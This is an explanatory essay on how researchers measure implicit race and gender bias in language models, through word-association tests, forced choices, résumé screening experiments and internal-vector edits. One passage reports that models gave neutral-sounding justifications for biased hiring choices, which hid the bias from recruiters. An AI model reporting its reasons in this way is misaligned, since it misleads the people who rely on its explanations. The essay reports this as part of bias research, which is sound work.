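BERT learned language by guessing hidden words, so researchers can also measure its associations through its guesses. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, hid the first word of "he is a programmer" and recorded the probability that BERT gave to "he". They then hid "programmer" as well, to see how likely "he" was without any information about the job:

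association = log [P("he" in "___ is a programmer") / P("he" in "___ is a ___")]

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2 for "he", and 0.05 and 0.1 for "she". The associations are log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 and log(0.05/0.1) = −0.69, and the bias score is the difference, 1.39. The calculation closely resembles pointwise mutual information, but uses BERT's predictions instead of counts from a text.

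With this method, Kurita and colleagues found significant effects for all five associations they tested, with effect sizes from 0.85 to 1.13. With the WEAT, they found none in the same model. But BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the African-American names, so the WEAT had little chance of reaching significance for race. The WEAT's effect size for race was 1.00, compared with 0.89 for the new method. GloVe's result for race also lost significance when the researchers tested it with the same shortened word lists.

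For race, the new method used sentences about "black people" and "white people" instead of names, so it shows an association with those phrases. Hodel and colleagues later found the association with names in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, also using probabilities.

The scores can also reflect a general tendency to associate words with one group. BERT associated 80.0% of positive character traits more strongly with "he" than with "she", but also 78.9% of negative ones. The 88.5% figure for well-paid jobs is therefore weaker evidence of a specific link between men and high pay than it appears.

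### Asking a chatbot to sort words

Researchers without access to a chatbot's vectors or probabilities can still ask it questions, but direct questions about groups now reveal little. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, had not worked hard enough to keep their job. When the question did not include enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

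Their LLM Word Association Test is less direct. A prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two names or group labels after each. The score is:

share of one list given to the stereotyped group + share of the other list given to the other group − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one test, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after 14 school subjects. It wrote "girl" after five of the seven arts and humanities subjects and "boy" after five of the seven sciences, so it scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it scored the maximum of 1 because it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words, including "lovely" and "joyful", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, including "agony" and "nasty".

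Between March and May 2024, Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca-7B. The prompts covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health. Nineteen of the 21 tests showed a significant association, and larger models tended to have higher scores.

The strongest associations linked the word "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons. The links between African or Arab names and negative words were weaker, and there were none for Asian or Hispanic names. Gay people were associated with positive words, so not every significant result reflected prejudice against a minority. The models in this study did not repeat the pattern in Google's 2017 scores for "I'm gay".

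Models still make negative associations with some other minorities, including transgender people. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models write "transgender" or "cisgender" (not transgender) after positive and negative words, in English and Spanish. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Lite, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini, and Llama 3 70B. They mostly paired the negative words with "transgender", especially words about appearance, risk and honesty, but showed no bias when asked directly.

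Hirsch and colleagues also told the models to give a medical appointment to one of two patients. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for mental health care and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care. When the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, the gaps narrowed but did not close. A test that counted only how often transgender patients got an appointment could miss these preferences, because they would partly cancel out.

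### From associations to choices

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations affect decisions. They had GPT-4 write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then choose one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give the wedding workshop to Julia. When it had to recommend one job candidate as an executive and another as a secretary, it tended to choose people with White-sounding names as executives and people with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names as secretaries.

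GPT-4's answers were more even-handed when each question was about one person. When asked whether a female student should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Asking a model to choose between two people can therefore reveal a preference that mostly doesn't show up in separate questions.

The word test predicted these decisions to some extent. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. But GPT-4 did the word test and then made the decision in the same prompt, so its word pairs may have influenced its decision. The decisions also involved the same stereotypes as the word lists. Similarly, in Katô and Miyao's coreference experiments, bias in the vectors predicted bias in an application only when the word lists matched.

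### What a forced choice can show

A forced choice turns a weak preference into a definite answer. Suppose a model assigns "white" a probability of 52% and "black" 48% after every pleasant word, and the reverse after every unpleasant one. If it always writes the more likely word, it scores 1. If it chooses at random according to the same probabilities, its average score is 0.52 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.04.

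The answers also depend on one another, so 16 words do not provide 16 independent measurements. Once a model has written "white" after "superb" and "lovely", continuing the pattern is a natural way to complete the list. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores with people's scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures reaction times.

The words "black" and "white" cause a further problem because they also name colours. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, using 9,232 prompts about negative traits, guilt and weapons. The table shows how often the model gave the response biased against Black people. For the word choices, 50% means no association.

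| prompt | before alignment | after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| direct question about "black" and "white" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| word choice, "black" or "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| word choice, explicitly about colours | | 93.6% |
| word choice, names such as "DeShawn" or "Jake" | | 38.5% |

Alignment training nearly eliminated agreement with the stereotype but made the word choices more one-sided. However, the aligned model responded to "black" and "white" almost exactly as it responded to colours. When the test used names instead, the model assigned the negative words to White people somewhat more often than to Black people. The very high scores for "black" are therefore poor evidence of how a model treats someone called DeShawn.

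Sun and colleagues think the model's safeguards work only when it represents a question as being about race. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by replacing its internal vectors for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". The share of biased word choices fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This supports their explanation, but the colour meaning doesn't account for the large association that remains.

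Another criticism concerns the choice of test. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2024) argues that such results should not be surprising, because alignment training changes how a model responds to prompts like those used in the training, and there are endless other prompts. Some associations are also worth keeping, such as historical facts about who worked outside the home. Since researchers have no agreed way to choose prompts, they can easily find some that produce a large effect. The post suggests prioritizing tasks that people are likely to use models for, such as ranking résumés.

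An alternative is to let a model answer freely. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) asked models for the words they associate with a cue word. The researchers built a network from the answers and simulated how thinking of one word brings others to mind. Psychologists give people the same word-association task, so the models' results can be compared directly with people's, and the comparison showed both similarities and differences.

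### Does reasoning change the answers?

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones gave the word test to four families of models with and without reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent results in the earlier study and ran each test 50 times. The table shows the average scores.

| models | without reasoning | with reasoning |
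|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the clearest because the researchers used the same model and changed only its reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so something other than reasoning may have contributed to the drop. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

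Apsel and Jones then tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. One of their test words was "cause", which people rate as neutral although it often appears near "damage" and "illness". Another was "restore", which often appears near "peace" and "health". The models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this.

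Reasoning seems to leave the associations in place but give some models a chance to apply what they learned in alignment training. It had its largest effects on the well-known stereotypes linking Black people with guilt and women with family. It had almost no effect on associations with skin tone or body weight, perhaps because words like "dark" and "thin" have many other uses. Apsel and Jones caution that the models may only have become better at this test.

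A follow-up question can have a similar effect. In *Could you be wrong*, a 2025 paper on prompts that make a model question itself, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own word pairs when asked whether it could be wrong. But when Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 moderate its own answers, it mostly failed to detect the bias.

Reasoning does not always help either. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to medicine, using word pairs such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" for patients of different races. They tested ten models between May and July 2025. The average score was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for social and economic status. DeepSeek's reasoning model did not score significantly lower than its standard model.

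A test closer to the original IAT avoids some of the problems with forced choices. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) gave the models questions with right answers. In one part, the model sorts words such as "salary" into either "male and career" or "female and family". In the other part, the categories are "female and career" and "male and family". "Salary" belongs with career in both parts, so a model unaffected by the stereotype should do equally well in each.

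| model | drop for career and family | drop for science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

The table shows how much less often each model chose the right pairing when that pairing went against the stereotype. The results for GPT-5, and for Gemini on science and arts, are indistinguishable from zero. Even the largest drop is only about seven words out of 80. Cohen and Kincaid did not test race. They used each model's default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering and Claude Sonnet 4 does not, so reasoning may explain part of the difference between the models.

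### Ranking résumés by their vectors

Some recruiting software ranks résumés without asking a chatbot to judge them. A text-embedding model turns the job advertisement and each résumé into a vector, and the software ranks the résumés by their cosine similarity to the advertisement. A name is part of the résumé, so it can change the vector slightly. If a résumé scores 0.812 with one name and 0.809 with another, the second version will rank below every candidate who scores between those figures, which could be a lot of people in a pool of thousands.

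Wilson and Caliskan tested how embedding models rank resumes in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). The models favoured White-associated names in most comparisons, which is consistent with the original WEAT results. Text-embedding models produce vectors instead of answers, so they usually get none of the training that teaches chatbots to avoid prejudice.

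The associations in embeddings still resemble those in a chatbot's answers. Bai and colleagues calculated WEAT scores from two OpenAI embedding models, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large. Across stereotypes, these scores correlated at 0.72 with GPT-4's scores on the word test. For individual prompts, the correlation was only 0.36, and GPT-4's word choices predicted its decisions better than the embeddings did.

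### Chatbots as hiring managers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiments with fictitious applicants on 14 chatbots released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created pairs of applicants who differed only in their first and last names, which came from the same lists the economists had used to test employers. Each model acted as a hiring manager and considered one applicant at a time, answering yes or no to whether it would offer a phone interview.

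GPT-3.5-turbo selected only the White applicant for an interview in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. In the rest, it gave both applicants the same answer. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 1.6 points among the large American employers that Kline and colleagues tested, after adjusting for employer and occupation. Without the adjustment, the employers' gap was 2.1 points. The table gives the gap for ten of the models, with a minus sign where Black applicants got more interviews.

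| model | gap in favour of White names, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (November 2024) | −0.16 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | −0.14 (not significant) |

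None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference on race or gender.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is their only example of the older generation. They also switched off reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, so a company that leaves it on might get different results. As in the earlier experiments, the names' rarity and associations with social class might also have affected the results.

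Comparing two names also can't show whether a model raises one applicant's score or lowers the other's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a résumé with no name as a baseline. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant lower scores with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. Other models gave named applicants higher scores. Some of the effect may therefore come from having any name on the résumé, whatever group it suggests.

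### Realistic details bring the gaps back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can pass a simple hiring test for bias and fail a more realistic one. In the simple test, models showed little bias when given real résumés from the information technology sector with different names and instructions not to discriminate.

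The researchers then added details that a real employer might include. They named a company such as Meta or General Motors, gave a location and copied a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some versions, they told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and Mistral-24B. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompts still included instructions against discrimination. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

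One likely reason is that the simple test can show only a small gap between groups. If a model accepts nearly everyone, a small preference changes few decisions. When only the best candidates can pass, many more are close to the cut-off, and the same preference can decide whether they pass. This would not explain every case, because Karvonen and Marks found that different combinations of details changed the bias in unpredictable ways.

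Removing the names would not always help. The researchers added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black university, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown or Emory. This was enough to produce a bias. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a recruiter reading them would not have noticed the bias.

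### Why the results point in opposite directions

Depending on the study, models favour White candidates, favour Black candidates or treat them alike. The type of question explains some of the difference. GPT-4 gave stereotyped answers when it had to assign one of two people to a high-status job and the other to a low-status one. In the résumé tests, the model gives a yes or no for each applicant, so it can accept both.

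Training is the other main possible explanation. A text-embedding model keeps the associations it learned from text, whereas alignment training teaches a chatbot to avoid answers that people would call prejudiced. This training may overcorrect. If raters often object to answers that disadvantage Black people or women and seldom object to the opposite, a model could learn to favour those groups. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment first reversed the bias and then, as the methods improved, moved models towards neutrality. The models that favoured Black applicants also tended to favour women, which is consistent with both preferences having the same cause.

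The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because companies do not publish enough about how they train their models to confirm it. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B come from the same company and the same year, yet one had a gap of 3.01 points and the other almost none. A direct test would give the same résumés to a model before and after alignment training, as Sun and colleagues did with word choices. In their test, the aligned model gave the negative words more often to White names than to names such as "DeShawn", a difference in the same direction as in the résumé studies.

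A model that shows no bias in one kind of test may still make the same associations. It could link "black" with "agony" in a list of words, describe Black and white people in equal terms when asked directly, and slightly prefer Black applicants for a job.

### Removing race and gender inside a chatbot

Karvonen and Marks also tried to fix the problem by changing the models' internal vectors, much as earlier researchers had removed the gender direction from word embeddings. They gave a model texts about people of each group and averaged its internal vectors. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u for race or gender. While the model reads a résumé, the program changes each internal vector v to:

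v′ = v + (m − v · u) × u

Here m is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If the averages for Black and White candidates are 3 and 1, every vector's position along u is set to 2. Setting it to 0 instead, as the original method for word vectors did, damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, including in the tests with university names. Where a model had shown no bias before the change, its average acceptance rate moved by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1 to 3.7 points for the Gemma 3 models. The change also worked on real résumés, which is encouraging because the researchers had worked out the directions from short, artificial descriptions of people. However, the change requires access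 to a model's internal vectors, which an employer using a chatbot from OpenAI or Google does not have.
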